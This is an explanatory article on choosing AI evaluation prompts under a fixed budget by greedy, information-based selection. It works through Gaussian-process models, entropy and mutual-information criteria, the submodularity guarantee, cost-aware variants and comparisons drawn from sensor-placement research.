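# Choosing evaluation prompts under a fixed budget by greedy information-based selection

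## What does it mean to choose evaluation prompts under a budget?

An AI evaluation consists of a set of test prompts, a rule for scoring the answers, and usually a summary number, such as the share of questions a model answered correctly or the share of requests that drew an unsafe reply. Evaluators often have thousands of prompts but only enough budget to run a fraction of them. Budgeted prompt selection is the problem of choosing that fraction so that its scores reveal as much as possible about the rest. Greedy information-based selection is one family of methods for doing this. The evaluator builds the list one prompt at a time, always adding the prompt that most increases a numerical measure of information or coverage.

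Evaluating AI models has become expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents on tasks such as coding and web navigation, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). This covered one run of each task. Running each task eight times to measure reliability as well would cost roughly $320,000.

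An evaluator has a prompt pool of N candidate prompts and must choose which n to run on the target model, the model under evaluation. The budget allows only n runs, with n well below N. (If prompts differ in price or length, the budget is a total amount of money or tokens instead.) A score function f gives the target model's score f(x) on each prompt x, but the evaluator doesn't know f(x) before running x. There are about 10^140 ways to choose 100 prompts from 1,000, too many to compare. The practical alternative is greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the prompt that most improves the measure of the set's value. It works well when that measure is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. The evaluator may fix the whole list in advance or use early scores to choose later prompts, and may also use the scores to decide when to stop, as in the UK AI Security Institute's tool from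 *Optimal stopping*.

"Prompt selection" also refers to a different task, searching for the instruction that makes a model perform best, as in *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026).

### What the evaluator wants to know

The evaluator usually wants the average score. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation framework from Google DeepMind, writes this as an integral of the score function, weighted by how likely each input is. For a finite pool with equal weights, the integral is the mean of the N scores. Wrong guesses about individual prompts do little harm to the average if they cancel out.

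Cancellation doesn't help someone who wants the score on each unrun prompt. *Active Evaluation Acquisition for Efficient LLM Benchmarking* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2024) starts from a leaderboard that already holds earlier models' scores on every prompt. The evaluator runs a fixed number of prompts on a new model, and a statistical model predicts the remaining scores. The best prompts to run are those that make these predictions most accurate. The evaluator can't optimise that accuracy directly, because checking it would require running the remaining prompts. Every selection method therefore needs a stand-in for accuracy, and measures of information are one kind.

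Ranking several models is easier in one respect, because an evaluator who only wants the order can drop any prompt that every model answers correctly. Such a prompt counts towards each average but cannot separate any two models. According to Hugging Face, Perlitz and colleagues cut the computation for HELM, Stanford's broad language-model benchmark, by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ordering; for agent benchmarks the comparable saving is a factor of 2 to 3.5. Models with close scores are harder to rank. Even on a benchmark of a few thousand items, a two-point gap between two models is often within the noise, according to *evalci* (2026), a paper on a Python library for comparing evaluation results.

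The last goal is to find failures. Huang and colleagues define the failure region as the set of inputs whose score, which measures the severity of an error, reaches some threshold. A selection that finds many failures overrepresents them, so its raw mean is a poor estimate of the overall average. A selection made to estimate the average can miss the failures altogether. If 10 prompts in a pool of 1,000 trigger an unsafe answer, a random draw of 100 contains none of them about 35% of the time.

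*Transductive Active Learning* (Hübotter, Treven and colleagues, 2024) separates the points one may sample from the points one wants to predict, and chooses samples to reduce uncertainty about the prediction targets. For an evaluator, the samples always come from the prompt pool, but the target may be one number (the average) or a long list (the score on every prompt not yet run). The best prompts to run can depend on which target the evaluator chooses.

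### The random sample

The baseline is a simple random sample. The evaluator draws n prompts uniformly without replacement, runs them and reports the mean. This takes no earlier scores and no theory about which prompts resemble which. Averaged over possible draws, the estimate equals the pool's true mean exactly, and it comes with an error bar. For right-or-wrong scores and a true accuracy p over the pool,

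standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) ].

The factor p(1 − p)/n is the usual variance of a sample proportion. The other factor is the finite-population correction, which accounts for the sample using up part of the pool and falls to zero when n = N. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of benchmark subsets on the same correction.

If we draw 100 prompts at random from a pool of 1,000, and the target model gets 80% of the pool right, the standard error before the finite-population correction is √(0.16/100), or 4.0 percentage points. The correction multiplies this by √(900/999), which gives 3.8 points. The estimate will be within about 7.4 points of the true accuracy in 95% of draws, and the typical (mean absolute) error is about 3.0 points. Halving the standard error takes 308 prompts, roughly three times the budget.

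So the correction barely matters when the evaluator draws a tenth of the pool. It matters when the share is sizeable, as in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), where the designs used between 29% and 80% of the available code repositories. The corrected figure measures only the distance from the score on this particular pool. If the pool is treated as a sample from a wider population of questions, which is how *evalci* frames an evaluation, the estimate for that population still has an error of about 1.3 points after the evaluator runs all 1,000 prompts.

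Published methods for choosing evaluation prompts can be less accurate than random selection. Ling and colleagues compared ways of shrinking 44 text benchmarks to a tenth of their size. Scores on random subsets differed from the full scores by 3.17 points on average. TinyBenchmarks and Anchor Points, which try to pick representative items, had average errors of 3.26 and 6.78 points. The researchers had an interest in the result because they were proposing a rival method, which had an average error of 2.67 points. Their method refines random sampling by drawing many random subsets and keeping the one on which a few cheap models score most like they do on a larger reference set.

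Random sampling doesn't protect against an unlucky draw. If the subset happens to be too easy, it inflates every model's score, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. Ling and colleagues show that testing more models on the same subset does not average this shared error away. But this tendency helps with ranking when models are tested on the same prompts. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate and their scores across prompts have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference between them is 3.8 points on one shared sample of 100 prompts, compared with 5.4 points on two separate samples.

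### Predicting the scores that nobody has paid for

Random sampling ignores similarities between prompts. A model that fails one long-division problem will probably fail the next, so running both adds little information. To use these similarities, the evaluator needs some evidence about which scores are correlated before running any prompts.

One source is the score matrix, a table of earlier models' scores with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. If two columns rise and fall together, a score on one prompt is evidence about the other. Huang and colleagues computed such covariances from five language models on four benchmarks and found clear blocks of prompts on which the models succeeded or failed together. Five models are very few for estimating covariances, and they plotted only the prompts with the highest and lowest average covariance, which would make blocks appear even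 in noisy data. Their general idea does not depend on that plot, however, and an evaluator with scores from hundreds of earlier models has much more evidence.

A new prompt has no column in the matrix, so the evaluator can instead use its embedding, a vector that a separate model computes from the prompt's text. Prompts with similar meanings get nearby vectors, and the evaluator hopes they will also get similar scores.

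Either kind of evidence can be used to build a kernel, a function k(x, x′) for how strongly we assume the scores on prompts x and x′ vary together. With a score matrix, the kernel can be the covariance between the two prompts' columns. With embeddings, a common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−½ × distance²), which equals 1 for identical vectors, 0.61 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.01 at distance 3. In practice, one divides the distance by a length-scale, which sets how far apart two prompts must be before the score on one no longer helps predict the score on the other.

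A kernel together with a mean function m(x), the score one would guess for each prompt beforehand, specifies a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over whole functions, under which the scores on any finite set of prompts are jointly Gaussian. The standard textbook is by Rasmussen and Williams (2006), *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, and its chapter *Regression* derives the two formulas on which most of the later methods rest. Let X be the prompts already run, y their observed scores, K the matrix of kernel values among them, and σ² the variance of the noise in a score (the same model may answer the same prompt differently on another day). Then for any other prompt x,

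posterior mean = m(x) + k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ (y − m(X))

posterior variance = k(x, x) − k(x, X) [K + σ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x).

Observing scores shifts the mean from its prior value in proportion to how far those scores were from their predicted values. It also reduces the prior variance by the amount that the observed prompts explain.

Suppose two prompts, A and B, have graded scores between 0 and 1. Each score has a prior mean of 0.6 and a prior variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 0.20). The scores have a correlation of 0.8, so their covariance is 0.032. The noise variance is 0.01. The evaluator runs A and observes a score of 0.9.

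- The weight on the surprise is 0.032/(0.04 + 0.01) = 0.64, so the posterior mean for B is 0.6 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.79.
- The posterior variance for B is 0.04 − 0.032²/0.05 = 0.0195, a standard deviation of 0.14.
- For the average of the two scores, the standard deviation falls from 0.19 to 0.10.

One run has thus removed about half of the variance on a prompt that the evaluator never ran.

The observed score of 0.9 affects only the mean. The variance would be the same if A had scored 0.2, and *Regression* points out that this is a general property of Gaussian distributions. An evaluator who has settled on a kernel can therefore compute how much uncertainty any set of prompts would remove, and choose the entire list, before running any of them. Huang and colleagues use this to prepare batches of prompts for parallel runs. If the evaluator re-estimates the kernel as scores come in, the variance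 depends on those scores and can no longer be computed in advance.

Because the variance does not depend on the scores, observing them cannot correct it when it is wrong. Suppose that A and B are in fact unrelated and the correlation of 0.8 was a mistake. The formula still gives a standard deviation of 0.14 for B, but the actual typical error is 0.25, which is worse than the 0.20 the evaluator would have had by ignoring A. A milder problem is that right-or-wrong scores take only the values 0 and 1, so they are not Gaussian and the formulas are only approximate for them.

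### Entropy and mutual information

Variance describes the uncertainty about one quantity. For a whole set of prompts the usual measure is entropy. A single Gaussian variable with variance v has entropy ½ log(2πe·v), as in *Targeted Active Learning for Bayesian Decision-Making* (2021). For d jointly Gaussian variables with covariance matrix Σ, *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning* (2024) has the general form:

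entropy = (d/2) log(2πe) + ½ log det Σ.

The determinant, det Σ, is what makes this useful for selection. It shrinks when the variables are correlated, so a set of near-duplicates has low joint entropy even if each prompt in it is very uncertain on its own. In the example, A and B together have 0.51 nats less entropy than two unrelated prompts with the same variances would have. (A nat is the unit of entropy that goes with natural logarithms.)

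Entropy for continuous quantities has no natural zero and can be negative. B's entropy is −0.19 nats before the evaluator runs A and −0.55 afterwards. Only the drop has a clear meaning, and that drop is the mutual information between the observed score on A and the underlying score on B. Hübotter and colleagues call the same quantity information gain and define it as the expected reduction in uncertainty about one thing from observing another. For Gaussian variables it comes straight from the variances:

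mutual information = ½ log(variance before / variance after) = ½ log(0.04/0.0195) = 0.36 nats.

Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero for unrelated prompts. It is also symmetric, so A's observed score gives the evaluator as much information about B's underlying score as B's underlying score would give about A's observed score. Without noise, the mutual information would be 0.51 nats, which is also the amount by which the correlation lowered the joint entropy. Noise in a single run therefore removes almost a third of the information.

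An evaluator can choose the prompts whose scores are most uncertain (highest entropy), or those whose scores have the most mutual information with the scores of the prompts left out. *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes* (Krause, Singh and Guestrin, 2008) considers the same choice for placing sensors. The two criteria can rank a prompt very differently if it is unlike anything else in the pool. Its score is highly uncertain, so it ranks well on entropy, but running it reveals almost nothing about any other prompt.

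## Why is picking prompts one at a time nearly as good as picking the best set?

Entropy and mutual information each assign a value F(S) to every set S of prompts, and the evaluator wants the set of n prompts with the highest value. There are about 3.4 × 10^41 ways to choose even 20 prompts from a pool of 1,000, and a computer that evaluated a billion sets per second would need about 10^25 years to check them all. Cleverer searches can skip many sets, but Chen, Ji and Saibaba (2026) point out in *Optimal Experimental Design for Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* that finding the most informative set is NP-hard even for a Gaussian process, which means that no known exact method is fast in every case.

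Greedy selection starts from the empty set. At each step the evaluator computes the marginal gain of every prompt x not yet chosen,

Δ(x | S) = F(S ∪ {x}) − F(S),

adds the prompt with the largest gain, and stops after n picks. Choosing 20 prompts from 1,000 takes 1,000 + 999 + … + 981 = 19,810 gain calculations, which is a small job. The catch is that greedy selection never takes a pick back, so an early choice that looked good on its own may fit badly with the later ones. How much this can cost depends on the shape of F.

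### Diminishing returns

The classical guarantee for greedy selection requires F to be normalized, monotone and submodular. F is normalized if the empty set has value 0, and monotone if adding a prompt never lowers the value. It is submodular if a prompt adds at least as much value to a set as to any larger set containing it, so Δ(x | S) ≥ Δ(x | T) whenever S is a subset of T and x is outside T.

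This example uses the correlated prompts A and B from earlier, with the same variances and noise. Let F be the information gain about the whole score function. Running either A or B alone gains 0.80 nats. A third prompt, C, is unrelated to both and has a slightly smaller prior variance (0.035 rather than 0.04), so it gains 0.75 nats. Once the evaluator has chosen A, B adds only 0.54 nats, while C still adds 0.75. Greedy selection therefore takes C second, although C gains the least on its own. Even an exact copy of A would add 0.29 nats, because a second run averages out some of the noise.

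### The 63% guarantee

Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection reaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible value when F is normalized, monotone and submodular. To prove this, let O be the best set of n prompts, OPT its value, and S_i the greedy set after i picks.

1. Adding prompts never lowers F, so OPT ≤ F(O ∪ S_i).
2. Now add the prompts of O to S_i one at a time. By submodularity, each adds no more than it would if it were the only one added. So F(O ∪ S_i) is at most F(S_i) plus the sum of the n separate gains Δ(o | S_i).
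3. None of these n gains exceeds the gain of the next greedy pick, because greedy selection takes the largest gain available. So OPT − F(S_i) ≤ n × [F(S_{i+1}) − F(S_i)].
4. Each pick therefore closes at least 1/n of the remaining gap to OPT. The gap starts at OPT, since the empty set has value 0, and after n picks it is at most (1 − 1/n)^n × OPT.

A greedy set of n prompts therefore achieves at least a fraction 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n of the best set's value. This fraction is 75% for two prompts, 67% for five and 64% for twenty, and it falls towards 1 − 1/e ≈ 63.2% as n grows.

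The same argument gives two other bounds. If the evaluator keeps picking past n, the gap keeps shrinking at the same rate, so 45 greedy picks are worth at least 90% as much as the best 20. The first two steps also hold for any set S, however the evaluator chose it, so OPT is at most F(S) plus the n largest gains from adding single remaining prompts to S. Suppose 20 chosen prompts are worth 8 nats and no remaining prompt would add more than 0.02. Then no set of 20 can be worth more than 8.4 nats, so the chosen set is within 5% of the best.

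The worst case can occur. Suppose a model's performance depends on four skills, and the value F of a set of prompts is the number of skills it tests. One prompt tests skills 1 and 2, another tests 3 and 4, and a third tests 1 and 3. Each has a value of 2, so greedy selection may start with the third. Either of the others then adds only one skill, for a total of 3. The best pair covers all 4, so greedy selection reaches exactly the 75% given by the formula. An evaluator can often fix this afterwards by swapping a chosen prompt for an unchosen one whenever the swap raises F. Alexanderian and Maio (2026), in *Submodularity of the Expected Information Gain in Infinite-Dimensional Linear Inverse Problems*, recommend such swaps, which keep the guarantee because they never lower F.

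For covering problems like this one, Feige proved in 1998 that no fast method can guarantee a better factor than 1 − 1/e in general, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Krause and Guestrin (2012) extended the result to information gain in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*. They replaced each item to be covered with a fair coin flip, and each covering set with an observation that reveals its coins. The information gain in bits then equals the number of coins revealed, so a better method for information gain would also be a better method for covering. Because their construction uses coins, it doesn't rule out a better factor for Gaussian scores.

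More computation can improve the guarantee slightly. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) studied methods that try every possible starting set of q items and complete each one greedily. For a set of 20 prompts, trying each prompt in the pool as the start raises the guarantee from 64.2% to 66.0%, but takes up to 1,000 times as much computation if the pool has 1,000 prompts. They also proved that no method using the same order of computation can guarantee more.

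A guaranteed minimum of 63% is too low to count as "nearly as good", so the case for greedy selection rests partly on real problems seldom being the worst case. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) applied the method to whole benchmarks rather than single prompts, and greedily chosen sets of three averaged at least 97% of the best possible value under two coverage criteria.

### Why information gain has diminishing returns

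For a Gaussian process observed with independent noise of variance σ², the information gain about the score function from running the prompts in S is ½ log det(I + K/σ²), where K is the matrix of kernel values among them. The determinant hides a simpler fact. When the evaluator adds prompt x, the gain is

Δ(x | S) = ½ log(1 + v/σ²),

where v is the posterior variance of the score on x, given the prompts in S. All three properties follow. The empty set gives no information. A variance is never negative, so no gain is negative. And posterior variance can only shrink as the set grows, so each gain can only shrink too. Crowley and Esnaola (2024), in *Submodularity of Mutual Information for Multivariate Gaussian Sources with Additive Noise*, prove this by matrix algebra for finitely many Gaussian variables. Alexanderian and Maio extend the result to unknowns with infinitely many dimensions, such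 as a function over a continuous space.

The formula also shows that if every prompt has the same noise, greedy selection for information gain picks the prompt with the largest posterior variance.

Krause and Guestrin's version requires the observations to be independent of one another once the hidden quantities are known, but the scores don't have to be Gaussian. Right-or-wrong answers can meet this condition. If each prompt has a hidden success probability and the target model's random errors on different prompts are unrelated, information about those probabilities has diminishing returns. The gains no longer have a simple formula, so the evaluator may have to estimate them by simulation. If each estimate is within ε of the truth, the greedy set's guaranteed value falls by at most 2nε.

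The condition can fail in an ordinary evaluation. Suppose an automated grader's strictness drifts from day to day, so that its errors on two answers marked on the same day have a correlation of 0.9. Running a reference prompt whose true score is already known gives no information about the score function by itself. But it shows how strict the grader is that day, which raises the gain from running A on the same day from 0.80 to 1.55 nats. Alexanderian and Maio note that correlated errors can break submodularity in this way.

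Whether the proof applies also depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. It covers information about the whole score function but not about the average alone, because scores on similar prompts stay correlated even when the evaluator knows the average over the pool. Krause and Guestrin give an extreme example of this problem, with two independent coin flips and a third quantity that is 1 when the coins differ and 0 when they match. Neither coin alone gives any information about the third quantity, but both together determine it.

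The guarantee also does not extend to choosing prompts by their value to a decision. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014), also by Krause and Guestrin, shows that the expected benefit of observations to a decision-maker need not be submodular, because several observations may be needed to justify changing an action. If a developer would delay a release only after two separate failures, one prompt alone may have no value, while adding a second may have a great deal.

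### The work behind each pick

Most of those 19,810 gain calculations are avoidable. Because gains only shrink, a gain computed at an earlier step is an upper bound on the gain now. Lazy greedy evaluation uses this as follows:

1. Compute every gain once, pick the best prompt and sort the others by their gains.
2. Recompute the gain of the prompt at the top of the list.
3. If it is still at least as large as the next figure on the list, pick that prompt. Otherwise move it down to its new place and return to step 2.

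In the example, after A is in the set, B heads the list with its old gain of 0.80. Recomputing B's gain gives 0.54, which is below C's. C's gain is still 0.75, so the evaluator picks C without recomputing the gain of any prompt whose old gain was below 0.75. This shortcut picks the same prompts as ordinary greedy selection, apart from ties, so it has the same guarantee. Without submodularity, an old gain may be lower than the current gain, so the shortcut can miss the best prompt.

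Each new pick also changes the posterior. Computing a fresh determinant for every candidate would be wasteful, because one observation changes the covariance between any two prompts a and b by a single product:

new k(a, b) = k(a, b) − k(a, x) k(x, b) / [k(x, x) + σ²].

Updating the whole table takes about N² operations per pick, which is more than necessary because the gains depend only on the variances. Pivoted Cholesky factorisation, a procedure from numerical linear algebra, computes one column of the table for each chosen prompt and uses it to update the N variances. The total number of operations grows as N × n², so choosing 20 prompts from 1,000 takes a few hundred thousand multiplications. With a pool of 100,000 prompts, the full table would have 10 billion entries, while the 20 columns have 2 million. Chen and colleagues use this factorisation as part of methods whose computation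 grows linearly with the number of candidates. Lazy evaluation adds little when all the variances can be updated this quickly. It is more useful for criteria whose gains take a lot of computation, such as those that need simulation.

### When prompts differ in price

A long agent task costs far more to run than a multiple-choice question. If the budget is in dollars or tokens, greedy selection by gain alone can use all of it on one task worth 1 nat when the same budget would cover a hundred unrelated questions worth 0.5 nats each. The natural fix is to pick the prompt that fits the remaining budget and has the largest gain per unit cost, Δ(x | S)/c(x), where c(x) is the cost of x.

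This rule can also fail badly. Suppose the budget is $100, and the pool consists of a $1 question worth 0.02 nats and a $100 agent task worth 1 nat. The question gives 0.02 nats per dollar and the task 0.01, so the evaluator buys the question. The remaining $99 isn't enough for the task, so the evaluator gets only 2% of the information the task would have given. That share falls towards zero as the question's price and information shrink in proportion.

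The fix is to compare the finished greedy set with the best affordable single prompt and keep whichever is worth more. This guarantees (1 − 1/e)/2 of the optimum, about 32%. To prove this, we discard every prompt that costs more than the entire budget, then follow the gain-per-cost rule until the top-ranked prompt, v, no longer fits. Let S be the set bought so far. Together S and v cost more than the budget, so the earlier proof, with money in place of the number of picks, shows that F(S ∪ {v}) is at least (1 − 1/e) × OPT. By diminishing returns, F(S ∪ {v}) is at most F(S) + F({v}), so at least one of those two terms is at least half of (1 − 1/e) × OPT.

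Evaluators can recover the full 63% by trying every affordable set of three prompts as a starting point and repeatedly adding the prompt with the highest gain per cost until the budget runs out. Krause and Guestrin estimate that this takes on the order of N⁵ calculations for N prompts, compared with N² for the simple repair. For 1,000 prompts, that is 10^15 calculations instead of a million. Nutov and Shoham (2020) proved in *Practical Budgeted Submodular Maximization* that starting from pairs is enough to reach 63%, and that about 43% is achievable without trying different starting sets.

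Accounting for subject size made a large difference in Smola's experiments with MMLU, a knowledge test whose 57 subjects contain between 100 and 1,534 questions each. The task was to run a new model on a few subjects and predict its scores on the rest. The selection criterion was facility location, which credits each subject with its similarity to the closest selected one. With a budget of 1% of the questions, the better-of-two rule chose subjects that explained 84% of the variance in the other scores. A greedy list that ignored size, cut off when the budget ran out, explained 37%, compared with 71% for random selection. Choosing the smallest subjects first also worked well, so much of the advantage probably came from fitting more subjects into the budget.

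### Criteria without the required properties

The mutual-information criterion, which measures how much the chosen scores reveal about the scores left out, is submodular but not monotone. It is zero for both the empty set and the full pool, which leaves nothing to predict, so it must fall at some point as prompts are added. Smola gives an example with two benchmarks whose scores have a correlation of 0.95, where the criterion is 1.16 nats after choosing one benchmark and drops to zero after choosing the other.

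Step 1 of the proof then fails, because adding the greedy picks to the best set may lower its value. Krause, Singh and Guestrin's work on sensor placement gives a weaker guarantee for this case. If adding an item to any set of up to 2n items never lowers the value by more than ε, greedy selection still reaches (1 − 1/e) × OPT − nε. Smola checked the size of the nε penalty for five benchmarks. It was at least 16% of the greedy value on MMLU and 29% on MTEB, a collection of tests for text-embedding models.

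Random Greedy, a randomized variant from Buchbinder and colleagues (2014), has a cleaner guarantee. In each round, the evaluator picks at random one of the n prompts with the largest gains. The candidates include dummy items with zero gain, so the evaluator never has to add a harmful prompt. For any submodular criterion that is never negative, the expected value of the chosen set is at least OPT/e, about 37% of the optimum. Randomness helps because any given prompt has at most a 1/n chance of being added in each round. A prompt that would spoil the best set therefore often stays out, and on average the best set keeps enough of its value for a weaker form of step 1 to hold.

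Random Greedy has a better theoretical guarantee than ordinary greedy selection, but it did not make better selections when Smola used mutual information to choose five benchmarks. It reached lower mutual information on all four of his main datasets, by 0.24 to 0.36 nats on average, and predicted the remaining scores no better. The theory is difficult because adding a benchmark can lower mutual information, but this never happened with ordinary greedy selection, where all 750 picks on each dataset had a positive gain.

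Other criteria, such as explained variance, are monotone but not submodular. Explained variance adds up the share of each item's variance that the selected items predict together. Suppose one benchmark measures only how well a model follows answer formats, a second mixes format-following with arithmetic, and three more measure arithmetic with some noise. The format benchmark alone predicts only part of the second. If the second is already selected, adding the format benchmark lets the evaluator subtract the effect of formatting and recover the arithmetic skill, which predicts the other three. In Smola's version of this example, formatting accounts for half of the second benchmark's variance and arithmetic for 90% of the variance in the last three. The gain from the format benchmark is then 1.5 when it is selected first and 1.85 when it is added after the second.

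The submodularity ratio, γ, measures how strong such effects are. For any set L of greedy picks and any group of at most n further items, we can divide the sum of the items' separate gains on top of L by their joint gain. The smallest such ratio is γ, which equals 1 for a submodular criterion and is lower when items are worth more together than apart. In step 2 of the proof, we must now divide the sum of separate gains by γ, so each pick closes at least γ/n of the gap. The guarantee becomes 1 − e^(−γ), a result that Smola credits to Das and Kempe. He computed γ exactly for pairs of benchmarks and found averages between 0.71 and 0.91, which give guarantees of 51% to 60%. For longer lists, the number of groups to check grows so fast that computing γ is impractical.

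### Value under an assumed kernel

Every percentage above compares one set's F with another's. Even with the right kernel, getting 63% of the information doesn't mean getting 63% of the accuracy, because information is measured on a logarithmic scale. For a single Gaussian quantity, 1.5 nats of information reduce the standard deviation to 22% of its original size, while 63% of that information reduces it to only 39%.

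With the wrong kernel, greedy selection still finds a set with a high F, but F may then be a poor measure of how useful the set is for the evaluation. An evaluator who is unsure which of several kernels to use can average their information gains. A sum of submodular functions is submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies to the average. This helps only if at least one of the kernels is roughly right.

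Smola's results show that the criterion can match actual accuracy closely on one dataset and poorly on another. On MMLU, with scores from 5,452 models, the estimated correlations implied that five subjects chosen for explained variance would account for 92.1% of the variance in the other scores, and on held-out models they accounted for 92.0%. On BenchPress, a table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks with two-thirds of its entries missing, the same calculation gave an estimate of 75.6%, but the actual predictions had slightly larger errors than guessing each benchmark's average score.

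## Which measures of information can guide the choice?

Greedy selection needs a measure F to maximise, and the choice of F may change which prompts the evaluator runs. The usual measures all use the same Gaussian process but differ in which scores they measure uncertainty about. This difference can change even the first prompt selected.

An example pool has six prompts: three unit-conversion questions, two contract-law questions and a riddle. Each of the five questions has a prior variance of 1. Any two conversion questions have a covariance of 0.8, and the two law questions have a covariance of 0.5. The conversion questions are uncorrelated with the law questions. The riddle has a prior variance of 1.2 and is uncorrelated with the other prompts. The noise variance σ² is 0.1 for every prompt.

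By the update given earlier, running prompt x lowers the covariance between any two prompts a and b by k(a, x) k(x, b)/[k(x, x) + σ²]. Running one conversion question therefore lowers the variance of each of the other two by 0.8²/1.1 = 0.58, from 1 to 0.42. Running one law question lowers the variance of the other by 0.5²/1.1 = 0.23, from 1 to 0.77. Running the riddle leaves the variances of the other five prompts unchanged.

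### Entropy, information gain and D-optimal design

The entropy criterion maximises the joint entropy of the chosen scores, which is the entropy of the first score, plus that of the second given the first, and so on. The greedy step therefore adds the prompt whose score has the highest entropy given the scores already chosen,

½ log[2πe(v + σ²)],

where v is the prompt's posterior variance. If all prompts have the same noise, this means taking the prompt with the largest posterior variance, which here is the riddle.

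Part of that entropy is only noise. Subtracting it leaves the information gain about the score function, in the form given earlier:

½ log[2πe(v + σ²)] − ½ log[2πeσ²] = ½ log(1 + v/σ²).

The riddle gains ½ ln 13 = 1.28 nats, and each of the other prompts gains ½ ln 11 = 1.20 nats. When the noise is equal, the subtraction lowers every prompt's score by the same amount, so the two criteria rank the prompts identically. After the evaluator picks the riddle, the five remaining questions tie. If the evaluator picks a conversion question next, the gain from each of the other two conversion questions falls to 0.82 nats, so a law question follows.

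Entropy and information gain can rank prompts differently when the prompts have unequal noise. Suppose an erratic grader marks one of the law questions, raising the noise variance of that question's score from 0.1 to 1. The score then has a total variance of 2, compared with 1.3 for the riddle, so the entropy criterion ranks the law question first, even though its information gain is only 0.35 nats, the lowest in the pool. Evaluators should use information gain when noise differs between prompts.

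Statisticians know information gain as Bayesian D-optimality. Classical experimental design chooses experiments for estimating the parameters of a linear model, and tries to make the covariance matrix of the estimation errors small. D-optimal designs minimise its determinant, A-optimal designs its trace (the sum of the variances) and E-optimal designs its largest eigenvalue. Krause and colleagues point out that all three are infinite when there are fewer observations than unknowns, as when an evaluator has 100 runs and 1,000 unknown scores, so a greedy algorithm cannot use them to compare candidates. The Bayesian versions avoid this problem by starting from a prior, such as a Gaussian process.

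Minimising the determinant of the posterior covariance is equivalent to minimising posterior entropy, and so to maximising information gain. Chen and colleagues also derive the formula ½ log det(I + K/σ²) from the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between the evaluator's beliefs before and after seeing the data. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

### Why sensor researchers turned to mutual information

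The entropy criterion seems to have a good justification. A researcher placing sensors wants as little uncertainty as possible about the places without one. The total entropy over all locations is fixed, and

H(all) = H(chosen) + H(rest | chosen),

so minimising the last term means maximising the entropy of the chosen locations. But this put sensors far apart along the edges of the area, where much of what a sensor could reveal lies outside the map. Jakkala and Akella (2023), in *Efficient Sensor Placement from Regression with Sparse Gaussian Processes*, trace this to the high variance of a Gaussian process far from its existing observations.

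The problem is that "the rest" shrinks with each choice, so H(rest | chosen) can fall because the chosen scores are informative about the others, or just because there is one fewer score to predict. Running the riddle lowers it by 1.55 nats, but only because the riddle's own score no longer has to be predicted.

The mutual-information criterion compares the uncertainty about the same left-out scores before and after:

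MI(chosen) = H(rest) − H(rest | chosen) = H(chosen) + H(rest) − H(all).

Moving prompt x from the rest to the chosen set raises H(chosen) by the entropy of x's score given the chosen scores. It also lowers H(rest) by the entropy of x's score given the other left-out scores. The gain is therefore

½ log(variance of x's score given the chosen scores / variance of x's score given the other left-out scores).

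A high numerator means that the chosen prompts don't yet cover x. A low denominator means that x has a lot in common with the prompts still left out. Krause and colleagues include the noise in both variances, which gives these gains for the first pick:

- **Conversion question:** the variance is 1.1 at first and 1.1 − 2 × 0.8²/(1.1 + 0.8) = 0.426 given the other two, so the gain is ½ ln(1.1/0.426) = 0.47 nats.
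- **Law question:** the variance is 1.1 at first and 1.1 − 0.5²/1.1 = 0.873 given the other, so the gain is 0.12 nats.
- **Riddle:** the variance is 1.3 either way, so the gain is 0.

The evaluator runs a conversion question first, then a law question, which adds 0.12 nats and brings the total to 0.59. No third prompt can raise that total. A second conversion question would add exactly 0, because two conversion scores give as much information about the third as one gives about the other two. The second law question would lower the total by 0.12 nats.

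Caselton and Zidek proposed mutual information for sensor placement in 1984, before Krause and colleagues took it up. Later papers by the same two researchers and their collaborators argued against it, and entropy remained the usual criterion. One objection was that mutual information excludes what a sensor reveals about its own location, which matters if the chosen locations hold a large part of the total uncertainty. This objection is stronger for evaluations than it was for weather stations, because a few dozen sensors cover almost none of a map, while an evaluator who runs 100 of 1,000 prompts observes a tenth of the pool directly.

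The other objection was that mutual information requires a good model of every location, while entropy requires one only for the chosen locations. Krause and colleagues answered that methods for estimating such models had improved. An evaluator's covariance estimates depend heavily on how many earlier models are in the score matrix. Covariances computed from five models' scores can vary in at most four independent directions. In a pool of thousands of prompts, the left-out scores then seem to predict any score almost perfectly, whether or not they really do. The denominator shrinks to roughly σ² for every prompt, so the evaluator first picks the prompt with the largest variance, just as under the entropy criterion.

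Krause and colleagues argued for mutual information in 2005 and tested it at length in the 2008 paper. They used temperatures from 46 sensors in a laboratory at Berkeley and rainfall from 167 regions of Washington and Oregon. Mutual information gave smaller prediction errors than entropy in almost every comparison, and on the rainfall data entropy often needed several more sensors to match it. They left out error bars because readings close together in time are not independent, and this dependence would have made the bars too narrow.

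Krause and colleagues also compared mutual information with classical A-, D- and E-optimal designs for predicting held-out locations. On the temperature data, mutual information had the smallest errors for every number of sensors above one. On a subset of 111 rainfall regions, D-optimal design did slightly better. The comparison is weak evidence against the classical criteria because they weren't optimised directly. Krause and colleagues instead solved an easier problem, in which a large budget of measurements can be split among locations in any proportion, and kept the locations with the largest shares.

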